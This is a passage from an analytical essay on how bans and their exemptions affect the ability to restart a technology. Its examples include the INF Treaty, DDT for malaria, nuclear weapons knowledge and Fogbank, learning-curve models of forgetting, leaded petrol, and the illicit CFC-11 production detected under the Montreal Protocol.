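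Public money supported both the research programmes and the commercial hunt that followed. The exemption may have sustained an industry that would otherwise have closed for lack of customers. But Japan might have gone on hunting without it. Japan formally objected to the moratorium in 1982, so was not bound by it, but withdrew the objection later in the decade under the threat of American sanctions. Norway kept its own objection and has hunted minke whales commercially since 1993. Without the research permits, Japan might have kept its objection too, or left the commission decades earlier.

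### Missiles on ships and aircraft

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned them from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty did not limit missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft, and it let each side remove the nuclear warheads and guidance systems before destroying a missile.

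This mattered most for cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft. The American ground-launched cruise missile was a version of the navy's Tomahawk. The United States destroyed the ground version but kept buying, improving and firing the naval one for the next three decades, so the manufacturer never had to relearn how to make the missile.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States launched a cruise missile from the ground on San Nicolas Island, off California, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The missile was a variant of the Tomahawk, fired from a type of launch tube that the navy installs on its ships. The United States had given notice in February that it would leave the treaty, and Congress had funded research on a new ground-launched missile in late 2017. The treaty allowed such research as long as nobody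 built or flew the missile.

A test flight took place 16 days after the ban ended, but the first deployment abroad took more than four and a half years. The US Army received its first battery of Typhon, a new launcher for Tomahawks and another naval missile, the SM-6, in late 2022. It sent a battery to the Philippines in April 2024, the first deployment abroad, and took the system to Japan for an exercise in September 2025. The missiles already existed, but the army also needed trained crews and allies willing to host them.

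Russia also had exempt weapons. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and at the end of 2025 it announced that the system was on duty in Belarus. The Pentagon described Oreshnik as based on the RS-26, which Russia had developed while the treaty was in force and tested at a range just beyond the treaty's upper limit.

American officials also accused Russia of using an exemption to hide a violation. The treaty allowed tests of sea-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land. They said Russia flew a missile called the 9M729 far beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test might have looked lawful on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied that the missile could fly that far.

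The treaty still removed missiles that could have hit European cities within minutes, and kept them out for about three decades. The United States was unwilling to give up its naval cruise missiles, and checking them aboard ships and submarines would have been difficult, so a treaty that covered them might never have been signed. The American Pershing II, a ballistic missile with no naval version in production, did not come back when the treaty ended.

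### DDT against malaria

DDT is an insecticide that stays in soil and animal fat for years and harms birds and other wildlife. Many countries stopped its use on farms from the 1970s onwards. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, bans DDT for most purposes but lets countries make and use it against insects that carry disease. This exemption is meant for places without a safe, effective and affordable local alternative.

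South Africa had learned shortly before why such an exemption might be needed. Its malaria programme had sprayed DDT inside houses for decades, and in 1996 it chose to switch to pyrethroids, a newer group of insecticides. Spraying had driven the mosquito *Anopheles funestus* out of the country, but it then returned, and pyrethroids no longer killed it reliably. Reported malaria cases rose from about 27,000 in 1996 to about 65,000 in 2000.

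The programme went back to DDT in 2000. Cases fell to about 27,000 in 2001 and 16,000 in 2002. DDT does not account for the whole decline, because KwaZulu-Natal, the worst-affected province, also introduced a much better malaria drug in 2001, and spraying in neighbouring Mozambique reduced the number of infections coming across the border. But there was evidence that the mosquitoes had become resistant to pyrethroids, so DDT probably helped a great deal.

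South Africa could return to DDT quickly because factories in Asia were still making it for malaria control and the country's own spray teams had kept working with other chemicals. The teams needed only another insecticide to spray to keep their skills, whatever the rules on DDT. If every country had closed its DDT factories in the 1990s, the teams would have been ready but would have had no DDT to spray.

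DDT also shows that an exemption need not bring back the banned use. Factories kept producing it for decades, yet it did not return as an ordinary farm chemical. Farmers had other insecticides, and governments had little reason to lift the ban for them. Some DDT meant for malaria control has probably ended up on farms, but that is a compliance problem rather than a return of the old market.

### Whether an exemption is worth the cost

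A ban can sometimes be adopted only if it includes an exemption. The INF Treaty and the whaling moratorium needed the support of governments that wanted to protect something, and a ban with a gap can still achieve most of what its supporters want. Exemptions also meet real needs, such as those of the malaria patients in South Africa. A ban that causes obvious suffering is likely to lose public support, so a humane exemption may help the ban stay in law even though it shortens the time needed to restart the banned technology.

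Permitted production weakens a ban most when the ban is meant to prevent a sudden return. A factory that makes pesticide for a malaria programme is little threat to a government worried about residues in food. But if an enemy has an active production line for a missile very similar to a banned one, a government has to assume that the line can make the banned missile too. The landmine treaty lets its members keep some mines for training, which poses much less risk because a limited stock does not keep a factory running.

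Exemptions also make violations harder to spot, because inspectors who can close an unlicensed brewery on sight have to test the product of a licensed one. Brewers advertised malt syrup as an ingredient for cookies, although it was common knowledge that people mostly used it to make beer at home. In 1921 federal agents seized 125 near-beer plants for breaking the law. The 1927 House report describes middlemen diluting medicinal whiskey and diverting some of it to drinkers before it reached the pharmacies.

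The timing of a ban can affect how many exempt uses develop. Local bans had cost some breweries part of their market before national Prohibition. Hernández finds that these breweries were 12% more likely than others to survive until 1933. Many had bought machinery for soft drinks while they could still sell some beer. A gradual ban gives an industry time to find lawful work for its plants, which is easier on workers and owners but can also keep the plants in operation.

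Lawmakers who want to allow an exemption without making the banned activity quick to restart can permit a use that is less like it. Making soft drinks used a brewery's bottling line but not its brewers' skills, and selling old whiskey gave distillers no practice. Existing stock eventually runs out, however, and the American government had to reopen distilleries when the whiskey ran low. A government in that position can limit the number of producers. The 1927 House bill would have licensed between two and six distilleries, mainly to make them cheaper to guard.

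Governments can also narrow an exemption as substitutes improve. Under the Stockholm Convention, countries that use DDT report on it every three years, and the members regularly review whether anyone still needs it. This gives malaria programmes time to find a better substitute, but the remaining producers have a reason to argue that none exists.

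## How fast technical knowledge is lost when production stops

American distillers lost much of their expertise in less than a decade of Prohibition. When the government let them make medicinal whiskey again in 1928, they struggled to find people who had run a still. Owners can maintain idle machines, but skilled workers take other jobs, retire and eventually die.

Sociologists have asked whether a country could forget how to design nuclear weapons. Economists have measured how much extra labour shipyards and aircraft factories need after a slowdown. A factory can become much slower without losing the ability to make its product, so the economists' numbers are less alarming than they look.

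### The argument that a weapon can be uninvented

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) disputes a common argument against nuclear disarmament, that nobody can uninvent the bomb. It distinguishes tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which people can write down or store in a file and copy exactly, as they can with an AI model's weights.

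MacKenzie and Spinardi start from the premise that designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as physics. People acquire this knowledge through practice, usually beside someone who already has it. If design stops and the designers train no successors, the knowledge is lost when they die. The textbooks would survive, but recreating the weapon would be closer to inventing it again than to copying it. In this sense, which MacKenzie and Spinardi call important though qualified, a society could uninvent nuclear weapons.

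Much of Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence concerns how long other countries took to copy the first American bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, reports that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the design in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they needed four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although it had sent several scientists to work on the American project, and its bomb differed significantly from the one it had set out to copy.

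These delays have other possible causes. The Soviet Union had to build a whole nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, so missing skills can account for only part of the four years. Britain lost its American sources when Congress restricted the sharing of nuclear information in 1946.

An American case avoids most of these complications. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, whose designers had access to all the written knowledge of the first, at Los Alamos. According to Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, their first two tests still failed. The physicists were competent and the country had plenty of material, so inexperience is a likely explanation. But Livermore was also testing designs very different from those at Los Alamos, and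 experienced designers might have failed with them too.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at both laboratories, which by then had large computer programs, known as codes, that simulate a nuclear explosion. The designers were emphatic that the codes did not remove the need for human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the United States were fully experienced, and their number was falling fast as they retired or left. Dennis estimates that an excellent astrophysicist needs about ten years to become a capable weapons designer, and that there were only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War.

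People whose jobs depend on being hard to replace have a reason to say they are. The small number of designers is stronger evidence that knowledge could be lost, because a few dozen retirements could remove most of the country's experience.

### How well the argument holds up

A team trying to rebuild a forgotten weapon would have one large advantage over its inventors, because it would know that the weapon can work. In 1940 American officials did not know whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction, and the government paid for research to find out before committing to full production. A later team could skip that question and budget for an outcome it knew was possible.

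Newcomers can also learn a great deal from written knowledge. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, a secret test that Livermore ran in the 1960s. The laboratory hired three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons and gave them only unclassified information, and they produced a credible design. But they never had to build anything. Dennis points out that the people who machine the parts and assemble the weapons have tacit knowledge of their own, so the experiment tested only part of what a country would need.

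Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and say that South Africa's programme did this to some extent. Their argument therefore applies better to the sophisticated warheads of the big nuclear powers than to a first, simple bomb. This limitation is serious if disarmed countries would race to rebuild in a crisis, as the strategist Thomas Schelling feared, because a crude bomb might be enough to win.

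People can also pass on skills without working side by side. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers later built the technique into machines, and a laboratory can now buy one and train its staff to use it. A similar change happened with cyclotrons, an early type of particle accelerator. Builders used to need one of the inventor's own students, but a company can now buy a sophisticated accelerator for industrial use.

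PCR became a standard product because thousands of laboratories wanted it, and a banned technology may have no such market. But general-purpose equipment keeps improving during a ban, and some of it may eventually replace skills that the original makers had to learn through practice. That would make reinvention easier even as the original experts died.

Some tacit knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down yet. Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007) recounts that Iranian centrifuges kept destroying themselves until engineers worked out that technicians had been assembling them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the machines. Iran lost a number of centrifuges and probably weeks of work before finding this out, but anyone can now learn it from one sentence in a physics magazine. A designer's judgement about whether a small change to a warhead matters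 is much harder to write down, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is strongest for this kind of knowledge.

The codes capture some of that judgement. Dennis, citing research by MacKenzie, Spinardi and the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, reports that 10% to 30% of American nuclear tests checked the codes rather than a particular weapon. Designers were often happy if a result came within 25% of the prediction. A future team that inherited the codes would have a record of how past weapons behaved, but it would still need people who could tell when a new design was too different for the predictions to be reliable.

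A country's other industries may also preserve related skills. Carrigan finds that states which built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost never recruited foreigners for significant parts of the work. They often sent their first generation of scientists to train in foreign laboratories, sometimes in the name of an energy programme, and brought them home afterwards. South Africa dismantled its weapons in the early 1990s but kept its nuclear energy industry. Its last weapons designers may die without successors, but the country will still have nuclear engineers who could learn much of the work.

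The effect of training no successors, which matters most for a ban, remains untested because no country has let its nuclear weapons designers die out and then tried to start again. MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted that even a ban on nuclear tests could cause a loss of knowledge. The United States has not held an explosive test since 1992, but it has kept employing designers and paying to train new ones. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its weapons magazine to how it preserves and passes on knowledge, including changes to how it teaches weapons work. The American experience shows that a wealthy government can slow the loss.

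Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" and will probably not stop a determined programme. Without it, a programme fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer. The evidence so far fits this description better than it fits uninvention. It also suggests that when skills are lost, restarting can take considerably longer but is still quite possible.

### Fogbank, a material nobody could make

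Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American warheads, including the W76, which the navy carries on submarine missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped for reasons other than a ban, and needed it again when it began refurbishing the W76 in 2000.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, had lost the knowledge of how to make a material called Fogbank, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The production plant, at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, had closed in the 1990s, and the government had dismantled all of it except a pilot plant that made small quantities for testing.

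NNSA knew about the problem and had a sensible plan. It would finish a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and develop an alternative material in case Fogbank proved too difficult. It then carried out each part badly or late:

- The new plant opened about a year behind its target of March 2005, which left half the planned time for learning the process. It was the first manufacturing facility that Y-12 had built in 30 years. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and disagreed with NNSA about safety rules.
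- Work in the pilot plant stopped after 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. It resumed in 2004 but never reached the planned amount.
- NNSA dropped the alternative material at the start because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. The navy also preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests.

In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort named "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the alternative material, and $24 million to keep the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles the warheads, ready to start. The $24 million included maintaining the technicians' skills during a year when they had no refurbished warheads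 to assemble.

The $69 million is small compared with the whole W76 programme, which NNSA then expected to cost about $3 billion. The one-year delay understates the restart time, because the schedule already allowed seven years. About eight years passed between the decision to resume production and a process that worked.

According to a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, summarised in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff had reconstructed the process from historical records and built a plant that met modern safety standards. The new Fogbank was purer than the old, which caused the trouble because the warhead needed one of the impurities that the new process removed. Engineers had to change the process to restore that impurity.

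The impurity in Fogbank doesn't quite fit the explanation often given for the case, that tacit knowledge was lost. If the original workers did not realise that the impurity mattered, they could not have passed that on, in writing or in person. The old process worked partly by luck. Keeping the old plant running would have preserved the material without anyone understanding why it worked, an advantage that archives and retired experts cannot offer.

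NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency blamed the closure of the plant and said that the retirement of experienced staff had only "complicated" restarting production. It added that the new material was at least as good as the original. The denial is technically defensible if a written recipe survived, but staff who followed the records could not make a usable product.

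Supporters of replacing old warhead designs with new ones cited Fogbank as a reason the country could not keep refurbishing the old ones forever. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* replied that NNSA had solved the problem once it made production a priority. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought poor planning had done at least as much harm as the loss of trained workers. GAO's account supports this, since the late opening of the plant matched the one-year delay almost exactly. Better management would have shortened the search for the missing impurity, but the search would still have been necessary. NNSA had already noted after an earlier refurbishment that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

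### A formula for forgetting

Economists approach the loss of skill through the learning curve, the tendency of a factory to need less labour per unit as it makes more of something. The simplest version depends on total output to date and assumes that experience never fades. To allow for forgetting, researchers use a stock of experience that can shrink:

*K(t)* = *λK(t − 1)* + *q(t)*

Here *K(t)* is the stock of experience at the end of period *t*, which might be a month, and *K(t − 1)* is the stock one period earlier. Output during the period, *q(t)*, adds to that stock. The retention rate, *λ* (lambda), is the fraction of old experience that carries over into the next period. If *λ* is 1, no experience is lost, and *K* is the factory's total output to date.

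Suppose a shipyard finishes four ships a month and *λ* is 0.75. Its experience can never exceed 16 ships' worth, because at that level it loses four ships' worth each month and gains four. If production stops, *q* is zero and the stock shrinks by a quarter every month. After a year, about 3% (0.75¹²) of the stock remains, which is about half a ship's worth if the yard started at 16.

The 0.75 comes from a 1990 study by the management researchers Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple. They used records of Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. The yards all worked from a standard design, so the researchers could compare one with another. Because they could not observe forgetting directly, they inferred it from how productivity changed as output rose and fell. When a yard needed more labour per ship than its total output would predict,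 and its recent output had been low, they attributed the difference to lost experience.

The same pattern can also appear when a yard switches to a different type of ship or loses skilled workers to the armed forces. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used primary sources from the US National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building. He found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had, and concluded that the rate "may well be zero".

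His revision often appears in a less drastic form. The blogger kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes the scholar César Hidalgo as saying that Argote and her colleagues found a loss of 15–25% a month and that Thompson reduced it to 3–6%, so a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right only at about 6% a month; at 3%, the yard would still have 69% of its knowledge after a year. Either way, the 75% monthly retention rate now looks far too low for the shipyards it came from.

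Lanier Benkard's 2000 study of the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body airliner, found a slower rate of loss. Lockheed built about 250 L-1011s, but deliveries fell from around 40 a year in the mid-1970s to around ten a year later in the decade. Labour per aircraft rose, though an ordinary learning curve would have predicted a fall. Benkard estimated that about 61% of experience survived from one year to the next. If production had stopped, about 0.7% (0.61¹⁰) would have remained after ten years.

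Here too, higher costs may have causes other than forgetting. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes work by Gerald Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, who analysed aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. They compared production costs for the L-1011 and MD-80 airliners before and after strikes. During a strike, workers get out of practice, but supervisors and managers take their places on the production line, so part of the organisation stays in practice. If costs are higher when the workers return, individual workers may have become slower or the strike may have disrupted the work, and neither would mean that the company had forgotten how to build the aircraft.

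### Why slower production is not lost ability

Engineers have used a rule of thumb for aircraft since the 1930s that each doubling of experience cuts the labour per unit by 20%. On that learning curve, a factory left with 3% of its former experience needs about three times as much labour for each unit, so it has lost much less than 97% of its ability to make the product. The extra labour could ruin a private company but would matter little to a government at war.

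The table applies this rule to the different retention rates. The last column compares the labour needed for the first unit after a one-year stop with the labour needed before the stop.

| Monthly retention | Source of the estimate | Left after 1 year | Left after 10 years | Labour per unit after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 3% | Almost nothing | 3.0 times |
| 94% | kingcnut, quoting Hidalgo on Thompson (fastest loss) | 48% | 0.06% | 1.3 times |
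| 96% | Benkard (61% a year) | 61% | 0.7% | 1.2 times |
| 97% | kingcnut, quoting Hidalgo on Thompson (slowest loss) | 69% | 3% | 1.1 times |
| 100% | Thompson (no forgetting) | 100% | 100% | No change |

At Benkard's rate, a factory that stopped for ten years would need about five times as much labour per unit when it restarted. At a retention rate of 75% a month, it would need more than 60,000 times as much. That figure is absurd, because the wartime yards built their first Liberty ships with no experience of the type and far less labour than that. The formula was not meant for such long gaps. Researchers fitted it to factories whose output rose and fell over a few years, and it has no minimum productivity level to represent what a competent newcomer could do with the drawings.

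Lockheed's L-1011 also shows that a company can become less efficient at building a product without forgetting how to build it. Lockheed kept delivering working airliners during the years when it was supposedly losing 39% of its experience annually, and it eventually left the business because the aircraft lost money.

NNSA could not get usable Fogbank by hiring three times as many people, because it lacked one necessary fact. Production recovered once engineers found it. A learning curve describes gradual changes in cost, so it would miss this kind of failure. The formula can therefore exaggerate the effect of a long stop on a simple product and understate the effect on a product with a step that nobody understands.

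It also leaves out suppliers. Lockheed could still buy engines and aluminium when its own output was low, because other aircraft makers kept those industries going. A ban that closed an entire industry might close the suppliers too, and a restarted factory would then have to wait for them to relearn their work.

### When the experts leave

Tacit knowledge may fade quite slowly within a person. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study, distinguishes procedures, such as the steps for operating a computer, from tasks of continuous control, such as riding a bicycle. People can forget much of a procedure but very little of a continuous control task. Paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning a task of each kind and returned up to 114 days later to repeat them. How much they forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away.

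MacKenzie and Spinardi also use cycling as their example of tacit knowledge. If other tacit skills resemble it, the skills that are hardest to write down last longest, and people can relearn many of the procedures they forget from a manual. Laboratory studies lasting a few months cannot show what happens to a weapons designer over twenty years. But the main danger is probably that the experts leave, rather than that they get out of practice.

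A workforce does not shrink at the formula's steady percentage rate. If designers' ages are spread evenly between 35 and 65 when their work stops, and they all retire at 65 and train nobody afterward, two-thirds will still be of working age after ten years and one-third after twenty. After thirty years, all will have retired, although some could still give advice. Restart time might therefore grow slowly for the first decade or two and then jump.

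Y-12 lost its people much faster than that. Almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had left by 2000, within about a decade of the plant's closure, presumably because they had little reason to wait for retirement once it shut. Some specialists will return to their trade if asked, as Elmo Beam did when the Stitzel company hired him to make whiskey, but someone has to know who they are and what they knew.

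How long skills last therefore depends greatly on which activities a ban forbids. A ban on production alone may scatter the factory workers within a few years, while designers keep working in universities and teaching students. If the ban also forbids research and training, nobody will replace the designers as they leave, and the last people with practical experience will eventually die.

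## Bans that removed a technology from use

The loss of experts matters only if somebody wants the technology back. Nobody seems to want leaded petrol back in cars, and campaigners often cite it, along with CFCs, chemical weapons and South Africa's atomic bombs, as proof that a ban can last. These are the best cases, but how much they prove depends on whether the ban made people stop using the technology or they were already giving it up.

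### Leaded petrol

In 1921 chemists working for General Motors in Ohio found that a little tetraethyl lead improved engine performance, and by the 1970s almost all petrol contained it, according to Chemistry World. The additive stops fuel from igniting too early in the cylinder, but it also puts lead into the air, where it harms the heart and children's brains.

Rich countries began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s and 1980s, and the UN Environment Programme began a final campaign against it in 2002, according to Voice of America's *UN Marks 'Official End' of Leaded Gasoline*. Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used it less than 20 years before the phase-out was complete. Algeria, the last of them, used up its supply in July 2021. Officials expect the change to prevent more than 1.2 million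 premature deaths a year.

Much of the early decline in leaded petrol came from a separate American rule limiting exhaust fumes. From the mid-1970s, it prompted car makers to fit catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so every new car fitted with one increased demand for unleaded petrol. Refiners could replace lead by processing crude oil differently or by blending in other additives, such as ethanol. Both cost slightly more than lead.

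Without national bans, the use of leaded fuel would probably still have declined, but it would have taken much longer to disappear and might have lasted for as long as poor countries had old cars. Lead was still the cheapest way to raise the fuel's octane, and old cars ran well on it. In 2010 Innospec, the main Western producer, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it.

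Small aircraft with piston engines still use leaded fuel because many of their engines need a higher octane rating than ordinary unleaded petrol provides. American regulators and the aviation industry aim to replace it by the end of 2030. Until then, this exempt use keeps tetraethyl lead in production, so a supplier could probably sell leaded petrol for cars again within months. But it now stays off the roads mostly because it would wreck the expensive catalytic converters in modern cars.

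### The Montreal Protocol

CFCs are a family of chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) and its later amendments banned them in stages:

| From | Limit on the main CFCs |
|---|---|
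| 1989 | Industrial countries hold production and consumption at about 1986 levels |
| 1994 | They cut both to 25% of those levels |
| 1996 | They cut both to zero, except for agreed essential uses and production for developing countries |
| 1999 | Developing countries freeze their own production and consumption |
| 2003–2007 | Industrial countries reduce what they make for developing countries, in three steps |
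| 2010 | Zero everywhere, except for essential uses |

The essential uses, mainly asthma inhalers, were small. The treaty's definition of production creates a larger exception, called feedstock use, by leaving out any CFC that a factory turns entirely into another chemical.

CFCs were not in decline when governments signed the treaty. Production of CFC-11, the main CFC used in foam, peaked in the late 1980s at 350,000 to 400,000 tonnes a year, according to TEAP (2019), the protocol's technical advisory panel. DuPont, the largest maker, had shelved its research on substitutes around 1980 and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely. The prospect of a ban therefore helped create the substitutes that made the ban tolerable. This makes CFCs a much better test of what a ban can do than leaded petrol.

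Few countries made CFCs, which helped the ban. In 1986, 24 industrial countries produced 908,000 of the world's 1.07 million tonnes. Trade rules gave other countries a reason to join the treaty. The New Zealand Government's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2000* (2000), for instance, prohibit imports of ozone-depleting chemicals from a country that neither belongs to the treaty nor complies with it. A country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and its export customers.

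Rich members had also provided over $3 billion through the treaty's Multilateral Fund by 2014, according to UNEP. The fund made agreements with seven countries that produced CFCs or related chemicals, including China, India and Mexico. Independent experts checked that the owners had dismantled the reactors, distillation towers and control equipment and made them unusable, and the fund could withhold money if they had not. Payments of this kind follow from the break-even rule for idle factories.

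### The return of CFC-11

After 2010 there should have been almost no new CFC-11. Old foam and cooling equipment still held well over a million tonnes of it, which scientists call the bank, and this leaks out over decades. Emissions should have fallen slowly as the bank shrank.

They rose instead. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that the world had emitted 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 a year from 2014 to 2016. The increase was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%. (The ranges are one standard deviation, so the true figure has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying inside them.)

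A simple calculation shows roughly where these figures come from. Emissions in a year equal the change in the amount in the air plus the amount that sunlight destroyed. In the mid-2010s, the air held about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11. A molecule lasts 57.5 years on average, so sunlight removes about 230/57.5, or 4 parts per trillion, each year. The measured concentration was falling by only 1, so emissions must have replaced the other 3. Since 100,000 tonnes adds about 4.3 parts per trillion, that required about 70,000 tonnes a year. The full models give nearly the same answer.

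Weather could distort the estimate. If less air than usual passes through the stratosphere, sunlight destroys less CFC-11, and its concentration falls more slowly even without new emissions. Montzka and colleagues warned that this might account for as much as half of the apparent increase. A later analysis that corrected for the winds arrived at 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes, which supported the earlier estimate but with greater uncertainty.

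Other measurements pointed to new emissions. Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere, and the gap in concentration between north and south widened by half after 2012. In computer simulations with constant emissions, the gap did not widen. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air samples with extra CFC-11 also began to contain extra industrial chemicals typical of eastern Asia.

The CFC-11 still stored in old products was an unlikely source of the rise in emissions. Old foam could explain the rise only if it had started leaking twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. Demolishing old buildings might release some CFC-11, but that increase should have appeared first in rich countries, which had used the most in the 1970s, and American emissions were falling. The remaining explanation was new production that nobody had reported.

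### How air samples locate a factory

Mauna Loa is too far from Asia to identify a country, let alone a province. For that, researchers need a station close to the source that measures every hour or two, like the one at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, a scientific assessment for the treaty's members, explain the method:

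1. The researchers separate the readings into a steady background, which is what clean air from far away contains, and short spikes, which come from pollution nearby.
2. They use weather records to work out where the air in each reading had been over the previous days. This gives a map of the places whose emissions could have reached the station, called a footprint.
3. They begin with a rough guess at emissions in each area and calculate the spikes that the station should have recorded.
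4. They adjust the guess until calculated and measured spikes agree as well as possible, giving less weight to the more uncertain information.

From a single spike, researchers can tell only that the source was somewhere upwind. Thousands of readings under different winds narrow down the location, because readings spike when the air has crossed an area with a large source but not otherwise. The largest uncertainty comes from the simulated winds rather than the chemical measurements, so teams often run several models and compare the results.

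Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, applied this approach to readings from Gosan and from Hateruma in Japan. CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase made up at least 40–60% of the global rise. The researchers found no significant increase in any other region with adequate monitoring.

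A monitoring station can usually locate sources within about 1,000 kilometres, and no station is close enough to cover South America, most of Africa or large parts of Asia. Nobody has found the source of the rest of the increase.

### Who was making it, and how it stopped

A separate investigation on the ground also pointed to eastern China. In July 2018 EIA, a group that campaigns against environmental crime, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Traders told the group that most of the country's foam industry used it because it was cheaper and better than the legal alternatives. The traders' claim about the whole industry is hard to check, but the companies had little reason to admit to offences they hadn't committed.

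TEAP also thought foam was the most likely use, and its explanation gives reason to doubt that substitutes will make a ban last. Many foam makers had switched from CFC-11 to HCFC-141b, which does less harm to ozone. But the treaty restricts HCFC-141b as well, and from 2013 it became scarcer and more expensive. Foam makers could return to CFC-11 with only slight changes to the recipe, and one seller was offering CFC-11 at $2,200 a tonne.

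Most of the CFC-11 in such foam stays there at first, so production must have been much larger than the extra emissions. TEAP's most likely scenario required production of 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. Legal production in all developing countries combined had peaked at 46,000 tonnes in 1997, so on these figures the illegal industry was about as large as the legal one had ever been there, or larger.

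CFC-11 could still be made after the old CFC plants were dismantled. The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) concluded that a small operator could make low-grade CFC-11 with minimal equipment, and that large factories producing legal refrigerants could make CFC-11 after some adjustment. In the mid-2010s, China and the European Union each had enough spare capacity in these large factories to make over 50,000 tonnes a year, though TEAP thought monitoring made this use unlikely.

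The Chinese authorities inspected 19 foam companies after the campaigners' report. EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, quoting a letter from the Chinese embassy in London, reports that they cleared 12, found CFC-11 at one and were still investigating six. The authorities also caught two illegal producers. Inspectors never found nearly enough production to explain the CFC-11 measured in the air, so the main factories may have closed before inspectors reached them.

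Chipperfield and colleagues report that global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning roughly to their level before the increase. Emissions from eastern China in 2019 were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 level, which accounts for 60 ± 30% of the global decline. The violation had gone on for about five years before scientists made it public, and was largely over a year later.

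The unexpected emissions did modest damage because they ended so soon. They came to between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes by 2019, and should delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide. Foam in eastern China may still hold another 112,000 tonnes. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the phase-out of CFC-12, the other main CFC, has succeeded there.

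The legal exemption for feedstock may delay ozone recovery more than illegal CFC-11 production does. Negotiators assumed that very little feedstock would leak when they exempted it. IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* (2026), a summary from an international refrigeration body, puts future leaks of ozone-depleting feedstocks at 3.6% of production, up from an earlier estimate of 0.5%. Without new measures, these leaks could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years. The comparison is inexact because this projection runs to the end of the century and covers many chemicals besides CFC-11, but the difference is large.

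The Montreal Protocol removed CFCs from ordinary use against the wishes of an industry that was still growing, but they are not hard to bring back. As long as CFC-11 is easy to make and works so well in foam, the ban depends on air sampling to detect new emissions.

### Chemical weapons

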